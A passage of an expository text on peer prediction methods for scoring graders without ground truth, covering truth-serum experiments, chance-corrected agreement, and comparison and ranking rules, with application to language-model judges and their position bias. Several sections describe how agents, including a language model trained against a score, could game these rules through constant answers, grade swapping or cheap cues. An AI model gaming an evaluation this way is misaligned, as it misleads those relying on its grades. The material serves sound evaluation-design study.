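Agents can have different priors if the asker controls when each one sees the item. In *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, Witkowski and Parkes have each agent forecast a peer's opinion of the item before and after seeing the item itself. If an agent's forecast that a peer will find a restaurant suitable rises from 20% to 40% after it reads the menu and floor plan, the asker infers that the agent found the restaurant suitable. This is easy to arrange with a language model because the asker chooses what goes into each prompt, though the model may already know about a famous restaurant.

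| Method | Fewest agents | Possible answers | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original serum | Many; the number depends on the prior | Any number | Common prior, same forecast for same signal |
| Adjusted forecast | 3 | 2 | Common prior |
| Match divided by peer's forecast | 2 | Any number | Common prior, self-predicting beliefs |
| Penalty for inconsistent forecasts | 2, or 3 without a set threshold | Any number | Same signal leads to more similar forecasts |
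| Forecasts before and after | 2 | 2 | Asker controls when agents see the item |

Another variant, choice-matching, replaces the forecast of other agents' answers with a related question that the asker can check.

### Experiments with invented names

Weaver and Prelec tested whether the serum makes people more honest by asking participants which names and terms they recognised. They made up a third of the items so that they could detect false answers. Some participants also got a bonus for every item they claimed to know, which gave them a reason to exaggerate.

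The first experiment had 133 participants and 72 items. In the serum groups, the top-scoring third of participants won $25 each, as did a randomly chosen third in the other groups. The bonus was 10 cents per item. The second experiment had 117 participants and 60 items. Participants in the serum groups earned 1.5 times their information score in dollars and saw the payment after each item. The bonus rose to 25 cents.

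| Invented items "recognised" | No serum | No serum, bonus | Serum | Serum, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second experiment | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

Recognition of real items fell only from 58% to 57% without the bonus in the first experiment and from 58% to 54% in the second, so participants were not simply denying everything. They also spent longer on the first questionnaire with the serum (7 minutes 23 seconds against 6 minutes 28 seconds), which suggests they took more care.

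Honest answers scored higher in the serum groups. In the first experiment, claiming to know an invented item scored −0.99 on average, while denying it scored 0.34. But when Weaver and Prelec calculated scores for the group that had only the bonus, claiming to know an invented item scored 0.23 and denying it scored 0.08. The formula rewards any answer that is more common than participants predicted, so it can reward exaggeration when participants underestimate how much others exaggerate.

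Another experiment, with 70 participants, compared the serum with a signed oath to tell the truth. Every participant earned 15 cents for each item they claimed to know. Those under oath claimed to know 52% of the invented items, while those paid according to the serum claimed to know 21%.

Weaver and Prelec also asked 114 people to vote on giving $4 each to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. Support was 44% when the vote was binding and 76% when it was hypothetical. Adding the serum to the hypothetical vote lowered support to 47%. Barrage and Lee had found a weaker effect in a similar study in 2010, with 40% support in real votes, 81% in hypothetical ones and 66% in hypothetical ones with the serum.

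Results for opinions on rating scales are less encouraging. Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, tried to replicate an earlier finding that the serum changed these answers, and found no significant difference between groups with and without the incentive. Their study could have missed a small effect.

### Testing the score or the promise

In most of these experiments, the researchers told participants that honest answers would earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and objects that such studies test whether people believe the statement. If participants believe it, they may answer honestly even if the researchers never calculate a score. The statement may also be false, because honesty is the best reply only if the other participants are honest and the remaining assumptions hold. Lehmann cites one study in which honest participants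 did not maximise their rewards, and warns that people may stop trusting such instructions if researchers overuse them.

The objection applies to the first of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, the comparison with the oath and the donation vote. It also applies to *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017). In that study, people reported coin flips and dice rolls and earned extra for heads and high numbers, and the study compared their totals with what chance would produce. Participants reported more honestly if they had read that MIT research had led to an algorithm for detecting truth telling and that the top third would earn a 50-cent bonus. Lehmann notes that showing participants their scores during the task added little, so most of the improvement came from the announcement.

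The objection only partly applies to Weaver and Prelec's second experiment. Participants had read at the start that telling the truth pays, but those who also had the bonus claimed fewer invented items as they saw more payments. The drop was about 18 percentage points over the survey, which is hard to attribute to the earlier statement.

Their third experiment is better evidence because nobody asked its 27 participants to be honest. They learned only that their pay would depend on their own answers and those of earlier participants. Over the whole survey, they claimed to know 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% for the earlier group without the serum and 13% for the group with it. In the last quarter, their rate was the lowest of the three, but only the difference from the group without the serum was statistically significant.

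This shows that people can learn honesty from the payments alone, as a developer might hope a language model would when fine-tuned on the score. It doesn't show that a group would find the honest equilibrium without help. The participants made no forecasts, and Weaver and Prelec took the payments from the second experiment, where people had already been fairly honest, so one participant's exaggeration could not change what the next one earned.

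Lehmann also describes a test by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee of a related method, *peer betting*. In the simplest bet, an agent buys or sells an asset whose value is the share of agents that buy. If the asset can be worth up to a dollar and its price is 25 cents, an agent that expects 40% of its peers to find the restaurant suitable should buy, and one that expects 15% should sell. The experimenters explained the payments in full and gave no hint that honesty was best.

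Participants had to work out which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the "true" one, and could do an unpaid task to draw another marble from the true box. Those who bet on their peers' answers did more of these tasks than those without an incentive, but fewer than those who bet on the correct answer. The extra draws made their guesses more accurate. However, a separate study of a very similar betting method found no effect on truthful reporting.

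## Scoring a whole batch of grades together

An asker with many similar essays does not need the prior. They can measure from the batch how often two agents' grades match on the same essay and how often they match on two different essays. Matches across different essays can only come from chance or habit, so the asker can subtract that rate from the same-essay rate.

### Subtracting chance agreement

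Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed such a rule for online courses and crowdsourcing sites, where a grader has no opinion until she does the work. It covers questions with two possible answers. The simplest version needs three essays:

1. Both agents grade essay 1, and each scores 1 point if their grades match.
2. The asker compares the agent's grade on essay 2 with the peer's grade on essay 3, and deducts 1 point if those match.

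The agents must not know which essay will serve which purpose. In the two-grade example used earlier, honest agents give the same essay the same grade 59% of the time. Their grades on different essays are independent, so both are an A with probability 0.35² and both are a B with probability 0.65², for a 54.5% chance of matching. Honest grading therefore earns 0.59 − 0.545 = 0.045 on average.

| Agent's behaviour, with an honest peer | Match on the same essay | Match on different essays | Average score |
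|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and reports honestly | 0.59 | 0.545 | 0.045 |
| Always writes A | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Always writes B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Reads and reports the opposite | 0.41 | 0.455 | −0.045 |

If both agents always write A, they always match on essay 1, but they also always match on essays 2 and 3, so they score 0. The 1/prior rule gave the same behaviour more than twice the score of honest grading.

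Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that reading carefully and reporting honestly is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays the agents more. This holds even if the agents differ in skill or change their approach from essay to essay, as long as a careful reader is right at least half the time. They also consider a panel that might include a trusted agent, one who is honest and right more often than not. If each essay has any chance of being graded by such an agent, honest work is essentially the only equilibrium, even if the asker doesn't know who the trusted agent is. When the chance is very small, though, the asker would presumably have to pay a great deal to make reading worthwhile.

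The reward of 0.045 is small because only one essay in ten is strong. It would be 0.125 if half were strong and 0 if all were weak. To cover a reading that costs one cent, the asker must pay more than 22 cents per point. Scores can be negative, so Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 to each, which brings the average payment to about 23 cents.

The scores are also very noisy. An honest agent gains 1 point about 27% of the time and loses 1 point about 22% of the time, so it needs nearly 1,000 independent scores before its expected average is two standard errors above zero. Shnayder and colleagues mention the option of averaging the deduction over many pairs of essays, which reduces the requirement to about 420 shared essays.

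### Grades that are close to each other

One way to extend the rule to grades A to E is to count only exact matches. Shnayder and colleagues show that this works if an agent's seeing one grade makes its peer less likely to see any other. That may be true of unordered answers, such as whether an animal swims, flies or walks, but it is rarely true of ordered grades, because an agent that sees an A has reason to expect an A or a B from its peer. They checked the condition on 325,523 peer assessments of 104 questions from online courses. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with four or five.

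To see what goes wrong, suppose agents give 20% As, 30% Bs and 50% Cs. For each pair of grades, we compute the probability that two agents give that pair to the same essay, minus the probability that they would do so if their grades were independent.

| | Peer sees A | Peer sees B | Peer sees C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sees A | 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06 | 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02 | 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08 |
| Agent sees B | 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02 | 0.12 − 0.09 = 0.03 | 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05 |
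| Agent sees C | 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08 | 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05 | 0.38 − 0.25 = 0.13 |

If only exact matches count, honest agents earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.22. Two agents that write B whenever they see an A or a B also earn the two entries of 0.02, for a total of 0.26, so they earn more by hiding the difference between an A and a B.

The *Correlated Agreement* method of Shnayder and colleagues removes this advantage by counting every pair with a positive entry as a match. An A and a B now count as a match, both when the asker awards points and when it deducts them. Honest agents then collect all the positive entries and none of the negative ones, for a total of 0.26. No strategy can do better, because a strategy can only change which entries the agents collect. An agent that always writes the same grade collects whole rows or columns, each of which sums to zero.

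The method is *informed truthful*, which means that no combination of strategies scores higher on average than everyone being honest, and that any combination in which an agent ignores the essays scores strictly lower. Other strategies that use the essays may score as well as honesty. In the example, the rows for A and B have the same pattern of signs, so an agent that writes B for every A still scores 0.26. The method therefore rewards an agent for reading carefully enough to pick out the Cs, but gives it no extra reward for separating As from Bs.

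With five grades, each grade typically matches itself and its neighbours, so an A matches an A or a B, a B matches an A, a B or a C, and so on. No two rows are then alike, and merging grades lowers the score. Shnayder and colleagues found that in about half of their 104 questions, no two grades had the same pattern. They also prove that for some sets of grades, no rule of this general form can make honesty strictly best, even if the asker knows every number in the matrix.

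### Learning the matrix from the grades

The asker needs only the signs in the matrix, and can estimate them from the batch:

1. Split the essays at random into two halves.
2. In each half, count how often each pair of grades occurs on the same essay, and compare this with how often it would occur if the grades were independent.
3. Use the signs from the first half to score the second half, and the signs from the second half to score the first.

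Shnayder and colleagues point out that agents can't gain by misreporting to distort the matrix. Even agents who could choose the signs themselves would do best with the true signs and honest reports, because together these collect every positive entry. The remaining risk is estimation error. In their bound, the number of essays needed grows with the cube of the number of grades, so going from two grades to five requires about 16 times as many essays. Halving the tolerated error requires four times as many.

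Agents don't need to be equally good, but the signs must be the same for every pair of agents. If one model gives a C to respectable work and another gives it to work that nearly fails, the pooled matrix may be wrong for both.

*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2020) learns the whole scoring rule from the agents' reports. It scores each agent by the *mutual information* between its reports and a peer's, which measures how much one report tells you about the other and is zero when the two are independent. To estimate this, the asker trains a function to distinguish pairs of reports on the same item from pairs on different items. The better the function can tell them apart, the more information the reports share. A badly trained function can only underestimate the mutual information on average, so agents gain nothing by distorting its training.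 The method also works for continuous answers, such as a driver's commuting time, and in some cases needs exponentially fewer items than earlier methods.

### A guarantee with ten essays

The method in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) requires no learning. The asker splits the batch in two and, for each half, makes a table of how often each pair of grades occurs. The score is the product of the two tables' determinants. With two grades, A and B, a table's determinant is the number of essays to which both agents gave an A times the number to which both gave a B, minus the product of the two counts of disagreement.

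If an agent always writes A, one row of each table is empty and the score is 0. If it changes half of its As to Bs at random, the expected determinant halves in each table and the expected score falls to a quarter. Altering reports cannot increase the absolute value of the expected determinant, so honesty maximises an agent's average score whatever the other agents do. If the others ignore the essays, honesty merely ties for best, because every agent then averages 0. Kong accepts that no such method can reward effort when nobody else makes any.

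The guarantee requires twice as many essays as there are possible grades, so ten for grades A to E. In practice, ten is too few. With five essays in each half, a half's determinant is zero unless each agent gives every grade from A to E exactly once. If 20% of grades are As, 40% Bs, 25% Cs, 10% Ds and 5% Es, an agent has a 1.2% chance of doing this in one half. Both halves would have non-zero determinants in at most about one in 7,000 batches. Honest agents would still earn more on average than dishonest ones, but nearly all of them would score 0.

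### What no batch can reveal

An agent that writes B for every A and A for every B still passes on everything it learned. The swap changes the determinant's sign in both halves, so the product stays the same and so does the agent's score. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule penalises a single agent for swapping, because the rule assumes that agents' grades tend to agree. If all the agents swap, however, they score exactly the same as honest agents.

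*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) shows that this limit applies to every possible method. Suppose someone removes the names of the grades from one agent's answers but leaves the pattern of which grades go together. A method can make honesty strictly better than every alternative only if the asker knows enough to put the right names back. If there are only two possible grades, it is enough to know that the agents usually agree. Language models seem unlikely to all swap grades at once unless the prompt is unclear about which end of the scale is good.

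Zheng and colleagues also consider asking agents for a summary of their beliefs, such as an essay's expected quality. They study two agents whose signals are related only through the true quality, and an asker who scores each item separately and is unsure how the signals are distributed. The asker can then elicit a summary only if it reveals the agent's whole belief, so to get an expected grade, the asker would have to ask for the probability of each grade.

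### Agents that care about more than the average

All these guarantees concern average scores. Suppose the batch contains two essays and the asker uses each in turn as the shared essay. The asker also removes from the panel any agent that gets the worst possible score, −1. In the two-grade example, an honest agent gets −1 if it gives the essays different grades and its peer gives each the opposite grade. The chance of this is 2 × 0.205², or 8.4%. An agent that always writes A scores exactly 0, so an agent that cares mainly about staying on the panel should write A for both essays without reading them.

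Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger property, *stochastic dominance*. An honest agent must be at least as likely to reach any given score as an agent using any other strategy. Honesty is then best for every agent that prefers higher scores, whether it wants a bonus, a letter grade or just to avoid the bottom. They find that output agreement, the Peer Truth Serum and Correlated Agreement all lack this property unless the asker makes strong assumptions about how signals are related.

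The lottery tickets described earlier restore the property, but a single ticket per agent wastes most of the information in a large batch. Zhang and colleagues improve on this by dividing the essays into groups, holding a lottery for each group and averaging the results. They aim to preserve *sensitivity*, which is how much an agent's average score responds to its effort, relative to the random variation in the score. Dividing 100 essays into 50 pairs makes the score about seven times as sensitive as a single lottery would. Even so, only about a quarter of the essays effectively contribute to the sensitivity of Correlated Agreement in this form.

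*Enforced agreement* is a simpler rule for questions with two answers. The asker decides in advance how many As each agent will give, say 35 out of 100. If an agent gives too few, the asker changes randomly chosen Bs to As until there are 35, and does the reverse if it gives too many. The asker then counts how many of the agent's grades match the peer's. An agent that writes B on every essay ends up with 35 As in random places and gets 54.5 matches on average, while an honest agent averages just under 59.

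Zhang and colleagues simulated 50 agents labelling 500 items, using error rates from a real dataset about which chemical compounds were suitable for synthesis. Enforced agreement with a bonus for passing a threshold needed the smallest payment to get a given level of effort of any method they tried, and its advantage grew as the asker wanted more effort. With three or more grades, enforced agreement loses its stronger guarantee, because an agent may gain by swapping grades. The Peer Truth Serum with group lotteries was then the most sensitive of the methods that keep the guarantee.

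### Peer grading in a classroom

The Peer Truth Serum can use the frequency of each grade in the batch instead of a fixed prior. If everyone writes A, the frequency of A is 100% and a match scores only 1, down from 2.86 under the fixed prior. Honest work averages 1.10, so it now scores higher, as long as the group is large enough for the frequencies to be reliable and the agents' beliefs are self-predicting.

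In 2016 Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca tried this version in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss university, where students earned extra credit for grading each other's quizzes. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) reports that students rewarded by the Peer Truth Serum graded more accurately than those rewarded by simpler schemes. Lehmann calls the improvement slight but statistically significant and doubts whether the students understood the method, although the researchers did check their comprehension. A 2023 study of online workers' reports about themselves found a similarly small gain.

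The trial is encouraging because students did real grading that took effort. But as Burrell and Schoenebeck note, it doesn't show whether they read more carefully or only reported their grades more honestly. The difference matters for language models, because more computation might make a model read more carefully, but its honesty depends on what it is trying to do.

### Fair scores for individual graders

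A rule can reward honesty on average and still score individual graders unfairly. Burrell and Schoenebeck give the example of a student with an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F, who would not consider this equivalent to a B. They want *measurement integrity*, meaning that the scores agents actually receive reflect the quality of their reports. This property also matters to an asker who uses the scores to decide which language models to keep on a panel.

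The researchers simulated courses with 500 students and 1 to 15 assignments. For each assignment, every student graded four classmates' work from 0 to 10. Students differed in effort and in how harshly they graded, but all reported honestly. The researchers then compared each student's total score with the student's actual grading errors.

A simple rule that penalises the squared distance between a student's grade and the average grade for that piece of work gave the best results. Over many assignments, its scores tracked the students' errors almost perfectly. Most peer prediction methods did worse than plain output agreement. Kong's method gave everyone 0 unless the researchers changed the set-up, which is unsurprising with 11 possible grades and only four pieces of work per assignment.

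Results on 10,857 peer grades from four terms of an algorithms course at Northwestern University were noisier, but the same five methods performed best. Some of the final grades treated as the truth came from an algorithm that used the peer grades, which may have favoured the rule that rewards closeness to the average.

The squared-distance rule is easy to exploit. In further simulations with 100 students, Burrell and Schoenebeck had one honest student switch to a dishonest strategy and measured how far she rose in the ranking. She rose when she hedged, for example by reporting a 5 after seeing a 3 because the average piece of work deserves a 7. She also rose by giving everything a 10 when many others did the same.

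The best compromise was a mutual information method combined with a statistical model of the graders. The model estimates how harsh and how reliable each grader is, then uses those estimates to calculate how surprising a given pair of grades would be if they came from different pieces of work. None of the few simple dishonest strategies tested improved a student's average rank under the best version of this method, but a language model trained against the score could search through many more strategies.

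The squared-distance rule is reasonable for an asker who only wants to find out which models grade well and attaches no reward to the result. It still depends on the average grade being close to the truth, so if a panel shares a bias, the rule would penalise the one careful model. Once the score affects training or selection, the asker should use a less precise measure that is harder to exploit. Each model can also grade hundreds of essays, whereas a student grades four, and the larger number removes much of the noise that made the peer prediction scores unfair.

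### When the essays are too different

Every method in this section assumes that, before reading the items, an agent knows nothing that distinguishes one from another. Essays, for example, can differ in quality, and even in topic, as long as the topic doesn't help predict the grade.

Suppose half the batch comes from an advanced course and half from a beginners' course. Two agents give every advanced essay an A and every beginners' essay a B, without reading any of them. Their grades always match on the same essay and match half the time on two different essays, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule gives them a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, eleven times what honest agents scored in the original example. The rule subtracts only the agreement expected across the whole batch, so it doesn't remove the extra agreement that comes from both agents grading by course.

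The solution is to compare essays only within the same course, or to remove anything that identifies the course. Smaller groups leave fewer essays for estimating the matrix, so an asker with 60 essays from six courses may have too few in each for reliable scores. The essays also need to be independent, so near-copies should not count as separate items.

Most of the proofs assume that an agent treats every essay the same way. Shnayder and colleagues justify this assumption by giving each agent the essays in a different random order. With a language model, the asker can go further and present each essay in a separate conversation, so that the model can't base its grades on the order of the essays.

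Splitting the batch doesn't help with cues that take little effort to check, such as length, because they vary within a course. Shnayder and colleagues show that agents are sure to score higher by reading than by following a cue only if the positive entries in the matrix for the intended judgement add up to more than those in the matrix for the cue. Length could easily have the larger sum, because agents can agree on it perfectly.

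These methods can score restaurants of a similar type, but a batch that mixes banquet halls with coffee bars would reward agents for just reading the name. A fund with several hundred applications from startups at the same stage could also use these methods, but someone choosing between two startups has no batch to learn from.

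## Scoring comparisons and rankings

Suppose a shopper searches for a waterproof jacket on three search engines, which return result sets *a*, *b* and *c*. The asker wants to know which set is best, but asks each agent only which of two sets is better. Comparing two sets is often easier than grading them, because an agent can see that one has more relevant jackets without deciding whether either deserves a B. But comparisons don't behave like a batch of grades, so they need a different scoring rule.

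### Comparisons that share an item

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule estimates chance agreement from how often agents' answers match on different items, and subtracts it. When agents compare three sets of results in pairs, any two pairs share a set, so the answers for different pairs are linked. Suppose every quality ordering of the sets is equally likely and agents never make mistakes. If one agent prefers *a* to *b*, there is a two-thirds chance that another prefers *a* to *c*, because beating *b* is evidence that *a* is good.

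The meaning of "the first is better" also depends on how the asker orders each pair. The two agents' answers match two-thirds of the time if the asker lists the second pair as *a* and *c*, but one-third of the time if the asker lists it as *c* and *a*. The rule would subtract twice as much in the first case, although the search results are the same.

An asker with hundreds of unrelated searches could avoid the problem by taking one pair of result sets from each search and randomizing which comes first. This doesn't help an asker with a single search and a few result sets.

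### A bonus and a penalty

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, make use of the link between comparisons instead of trying to remove it. Their *bonus-penalty* method needs three agents, each of which compares one pair:

1. The first agent compares *a* with *b*.
2. The second agent compares *c* with *b*.
3. The third agent compares *c* with *a*.

The first agent earns a point if its answer matches the second agent's and loses a point if its answer matches the third agent's. Two answers match if both agents prefer the set named first in their pair or both prefer the set named second.

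If the first agent prefers *a* to *b*, it has reason to think that *a* is good and *b* is poor. It should therefore expect *c* to do better against *b* than against *a*. Suppose it believes that *c* beats *b* with probability 0.6 and beats *a* with probability 0.4. Its average payments are

- for saying "*a* is better": 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2
- for saying "*b* is better": 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2

(Chen, Feng and Yu double all the payments, so on their scale these are 0.4 and −0.4.)

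If *c* beats both other sets or loses to both, the bonus and penalty cancel out. If *c* beats *b* but loses to *a*, those two answers imply that *a* is better than *b*, and the first agent earns a point for saying so. The method thus rewards an agent for giving the answer that follows from the other two.

If the probabilities in the example are correct, an honest agent gains a point 36% of the time, loses one 16% of the time and otherwise gets nothing. Even agents that never make mistakes would average a third of a point, because *c* falls between *a* and *b* only a third of the time. The asker can reduce noise in the score by averaging over several choices of *c* and of the other two agents.

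Agents that always choose the set named first score 0, and agents that answer at random average 0. Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and that agents score no higher in any other equilibrium where they all use the same strategy. If every agent reverses its answers, they score the same as honest agents. Agents with different strategies might score higher, but this would take complicated coordination.

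Cues that take little effort to observe remain a problem. If every agent prefers the set with the lower average price, their answers are perfectly consistent and earn a third of a point on average, more than the honest agents earn in the example. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that an agent's answer depends only on its signal about which set is better.

The method is fairly easy to organise. No two agents have to judge the same pair, but for every pair that an agent judges, other agents must compare both members of that pair with some third set. Chen, Feng and Yu show that adding the missing comparisons makes a list of pairs at most six times longer.

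### What the method assumes about quality

The proof relies on *strong stochastic transitivity*. If *a* beats *b* more than half the time and *b* beats *c* more than half the time, then *a* must beat *c* more often than either of those:

Pr(*a* beats *c*) > max{Pr(*a* beats *b*), Pr(*b* beats *c*)}

Agents should find it easier to compare two sets of search results that are further apart in quality. They must also have no reason to favour any set before looking, so the asker should hide the names of the search engines.

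Lying can score better than honesty even if *a* beats *c* more than half the time. In a counterexample from Chen, Feng and Yu, the best set beats the middle one 90% of the time, the middle one beats the worst 90% of the time, and the best beats the worst only 60% of the time. This could happen if neighbouring sets contain nearly the same jackets at different prices, while the best and worst sets have little in common and are hard to compare. With these win rates, an agent that doesn't know the order in advance and prefers *a* to *b* should expect *c* to beat *b* 45% of the time and *a* 55% of the time. On average, it loses about 0.11 points if it answers honestly and gains the same amount if it lies.

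The method can still work when the violations are milder. In this example, honest reporting scores better than dishonest reporting as long as neighbouring sets beat each other less than 70% of the time.

### A test on sushi rankings

Chen, Feng and Yu tested the method on a Japanese survey in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They chose 249 women of similar age and background who had spent more than five minutes on their rankings. For each woman, they drew three kinds of sushi and two other respondents at random, calculated her payment from the rankings, and averaged the payment over 100 draws.

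With the real rankings, 76.3% of the women had a positive average payment, compared with about half when everyone's answers were random. Replacing only one woman's answers with random ones also tended to lower her payment. Among all 5,000 respondents, 78.5% had positive averages, so the result didn't depend on choosing similar people. The method worked reasonably well even though its main assumption, strong transitivity, held for only 69% of the possible triples of sushi in the smaller group.

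Nearly a quarter of the women had an average payment of zero or below, and those below zero would have earned more by reversing every answer. Some of this is chance, because the average payment was only about 0.07 points on the scale used here, and an average over 100 draws has a standard error of about the same size. A larger limitation is that nobody was paid according to the method. The test shows that honest answers would usually have earned more than random ones, but not that the payments would make people, or language models, more careful.

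### Scoring a whole ranking

An agent that can read all three sets could also rank them. In their 2026 paper on ordinal agreement, Chen and colleagues score a ranking pair by pair. An agent gains a point for each pair of items that it and a peer put in the same order, and loses a point for each pair they put in opposite orders. If one agent ranks the sets *a*, *b*, *c* and the other ranks them *a*, *c*, *b*, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so each scores 1.

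This is output agreement applied to pairs. When two sets look equally promising in advance, an agent has no safe guess like the B in the essay example, and if it prefers *a* to *b*, it should expect its peer to do so too. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty then gives an agent the best chance of reaching any given score. Their main condition is that an agent is more likely to see two items in the right order than in the wrong one, whatever it sees of the other items.

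If all the agents copy the order in which the asker lists the sets, they agree perfectly. The asker can prevent this by shuffling the labels separately for each agent. Shuffling doesn't remove cues that take little effort to use, though. The paper gives the example of reviewers who rank submissions by the authors' institutions.

In simulations with 25 agents, this score was more sensitive to a loss of accuracy than any other method tested, including the bonus-penalty method. It is probably the better choice when agents can rank several items at once. The bonus-penalty method is more useful when each agent sees only one pair, because ranking scores require at least two agents to judge the same pair.

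### Turning comparisons into a ranking

The usual tool for combining the answers is the *Bradley-Terry model*, published in 1952, which gives each item a positive score. If products *x* and *y* have scores *s*ₓ and *s*ᵧ, then

Pr(*x* beats *y*) = *s*ₓ / (*s*ₓ + *s*ᵧ)

Suppose agents prefer jacket *x* to jacket *y* in 20 of 30 comparisons, and *y* to jacket *z* in 20 of 30. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, since 4 / (4 + 2) and 2 / (2 + 1) are both two-thirds. Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well. The model predicts that *x* would beat *z* 80% of the time, although the agents never compared those two.

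If agents do compare *x* with *z*, and *x* wins only 21 of 30 times, no set of scores fits perfectly. The fitted scores are then the ones that make the observed results most likely, about 3.4, 2 and 1.2.

| | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| *x* beats *y* | 67% | 63% |
| *y* beats *z* | 67% | 63% |
| *x* beats *z* | 70% | 74% |

The ranking is still *x*, *y*, *z*, and each jacket's expected number of wins equals its actual number. *Fortytwo* (2025) describes a system that uses the same model to rank answers based on AI agents' judgements of one another. If one item wins every comparison, the scores become meaningless, because raising that item's score always improves the fit. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of language models' research ideas, uses only the ranks in such cases.

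The Bradley-Terry model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so it suits the bonus-penalty method, but it can't correct errors that the models share.

### The advantage of coming first

Language models' comparisons can depend on which item comes first. In *LeanSearch v2* (2026), the study closest to the shopping example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked four sets of search results for mathematical theorems. A search system's average rank was about half a place better when its results came first than when they came last. AI agents that choose products also show large position effects, and *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that these differ from model to model.

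The order of the answers can affect the strongest recent models much less. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) showed judges 1,850 pairs of answers in both orders. GPT-6 changed its verdict on 1.5% of the pairs from one benchmark and 0.9% of those from a harder one. JEV, a much cheaper judge, changed its verdict on 3.7% and 11.1%. For the harder benchmark's 350 pairs, GPT-4.1 mini chose whichever answer came first in 83 pairs and whichever came second in 16, so its verdict depended on the order for 28% of them.

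Matters of taste may be harder to judge than these benchmarks, which have reference answers. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight language models compared chatbot responses that contained advertising. On average, 31.4% of their verdicts were inconsistent when the order of the responses changed, and even the most consistent model had a rate of 24.4%. The models differed from those in Li and colleagues' study, so the subject matter may explain only part of the gap between the two studies.

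The usual remedy is to ask in both orders, in separate conversations. The asker can then combine the answers in one of two ways:

- **Keep only consistent verdicts.** In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders. *What Proves You Wrong* feeds only consistent verdicts into the Bradley-Terry model and lists the other pairs as unresolved.
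- **Average the probabilities.** If a judge gives *a* an 80% chance of being better when *a* comes first and 30% when *b* comes first, the average is 55%.

Discarding inconsistent verdicts probably loses little information. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges and found that their original verdicts agreed with the reference answer on 60% to 69% of the pairs where order made no difference, but on only 47% to 51% of the others, which is about chance level. Averaging is more useful when a judge gives meaningful probabilities. Li and colleagues found that averaging raised JEV's accuracy only from 89.9% to 90.7%. It made more difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was often confident in verdicts that depended on the order. After averaging, its confidence was a better guide to which verdicts were right.

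Asking an agent about a pair in both orders doubles the number of queries, and the two answers count as one comparison because they come from the same agent and pair. With a large panel, an asker can instead show each agent one order at random, so that the advantage of coming first averages out. An asker can also add that advantage to the Bradley-Terry model and estimate it along with the items' scores. *DIAL* (2026) does this with several language model judges.

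A verdict can stay the same when the two answers are swapped and still be wrong. Li and colleagues found that JEV's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 76.6% when the worse answer was written more elaborately, even with both orders included.

### Shoppers who want different things

Suppose a third of shoppers rank the result sets *a*, *b*, *c*, another third rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, and the rest rank them *c*, *a*, *b*. Two-thirds then prefer *a* to *b*, two-thirds prefer *b* to *c*, and two-thirds prefer *c* to *a*. These majority preferences form a cycle, so the group has no clear ranking even though each shopper does.

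The Bradley-Terry model gives all three sets the same score and predicts that every comparison is a toss-up, which is wrong for all three pairs. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) presents a more flexible model that can represent such cycles. It can predict the winner of each comparison more accurately, but it can't produce a common ranking, because no single ranking is consistent with all three results.

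The bonus-penalty method rewards lying in this group, where *c* beats *b* a third of the time and beats *a* two-thirds of the time. An agent that prefers *a* to *b* and knows these rates expects to lose a third of a point by saying so and to gain a third of a point by lying.

Polarised tastes cause a similar problem. Suppose 70% of the agents want the cheapest jackets and rank the sets *a*, *b*, *c*, while 30% want the widest choice and rank them *c*, *b*, *a*. When a minority agent compares *a* with *c*, an honest answer loses 0.4 points on average and a false one gains 0.4, so an agent that knows it is in the minority has a reason to imitate the majority. If the two groups are the same size, every answer earns 0 on average and the method gives no incentive. Chen, Feng and Yu warn of this problem, using early and late adopters of new phones as an example.

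If the asker knows which agents are like-minded, it can score them only against one another. Chen, Feng and Yu tried a related idea on data from Last.fm, a music site. The question was whether a user listened to Lady Gaga. Their method rewarded each user for matching a friend's answer and penalized matching a non-friend's. Honest answers gave 76% of users a positive average payment, compared with about half for random answers.

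With language models, the asker can often remove the disagreement by asking a more specific question. "Which set is better for someone who wants the cheapest waterproof jacket?" is more likely to produce a common ranking than "Which set is better?" An asker who serves shoppers with different priorities can ask a separate question for each group and keep the rankings separate.

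## Scoring written assessments with a language model

A paragraph of feedback on an essay is more useful to a student than a letter grade. But two careful agents will almost never write the same paragraph, so the asker can't count matches, and there are too many possible paragraphs to list in a table of probabilities. Language models help because they can estimate how probable a piece of text is and recognise when two differently worded texts make the same point.

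### How well one text predicts another

Suppose a peer's feedback on an essay says only that the second paragraph contradicts the thesis. A language model that has seen no other feedback gives this comment a probability of 2%. The asker then shows the model the agent's feedback and asks for the probability again.

| Agent's feedback | New probability of the peer's comment | Gain |
|---|---|---|
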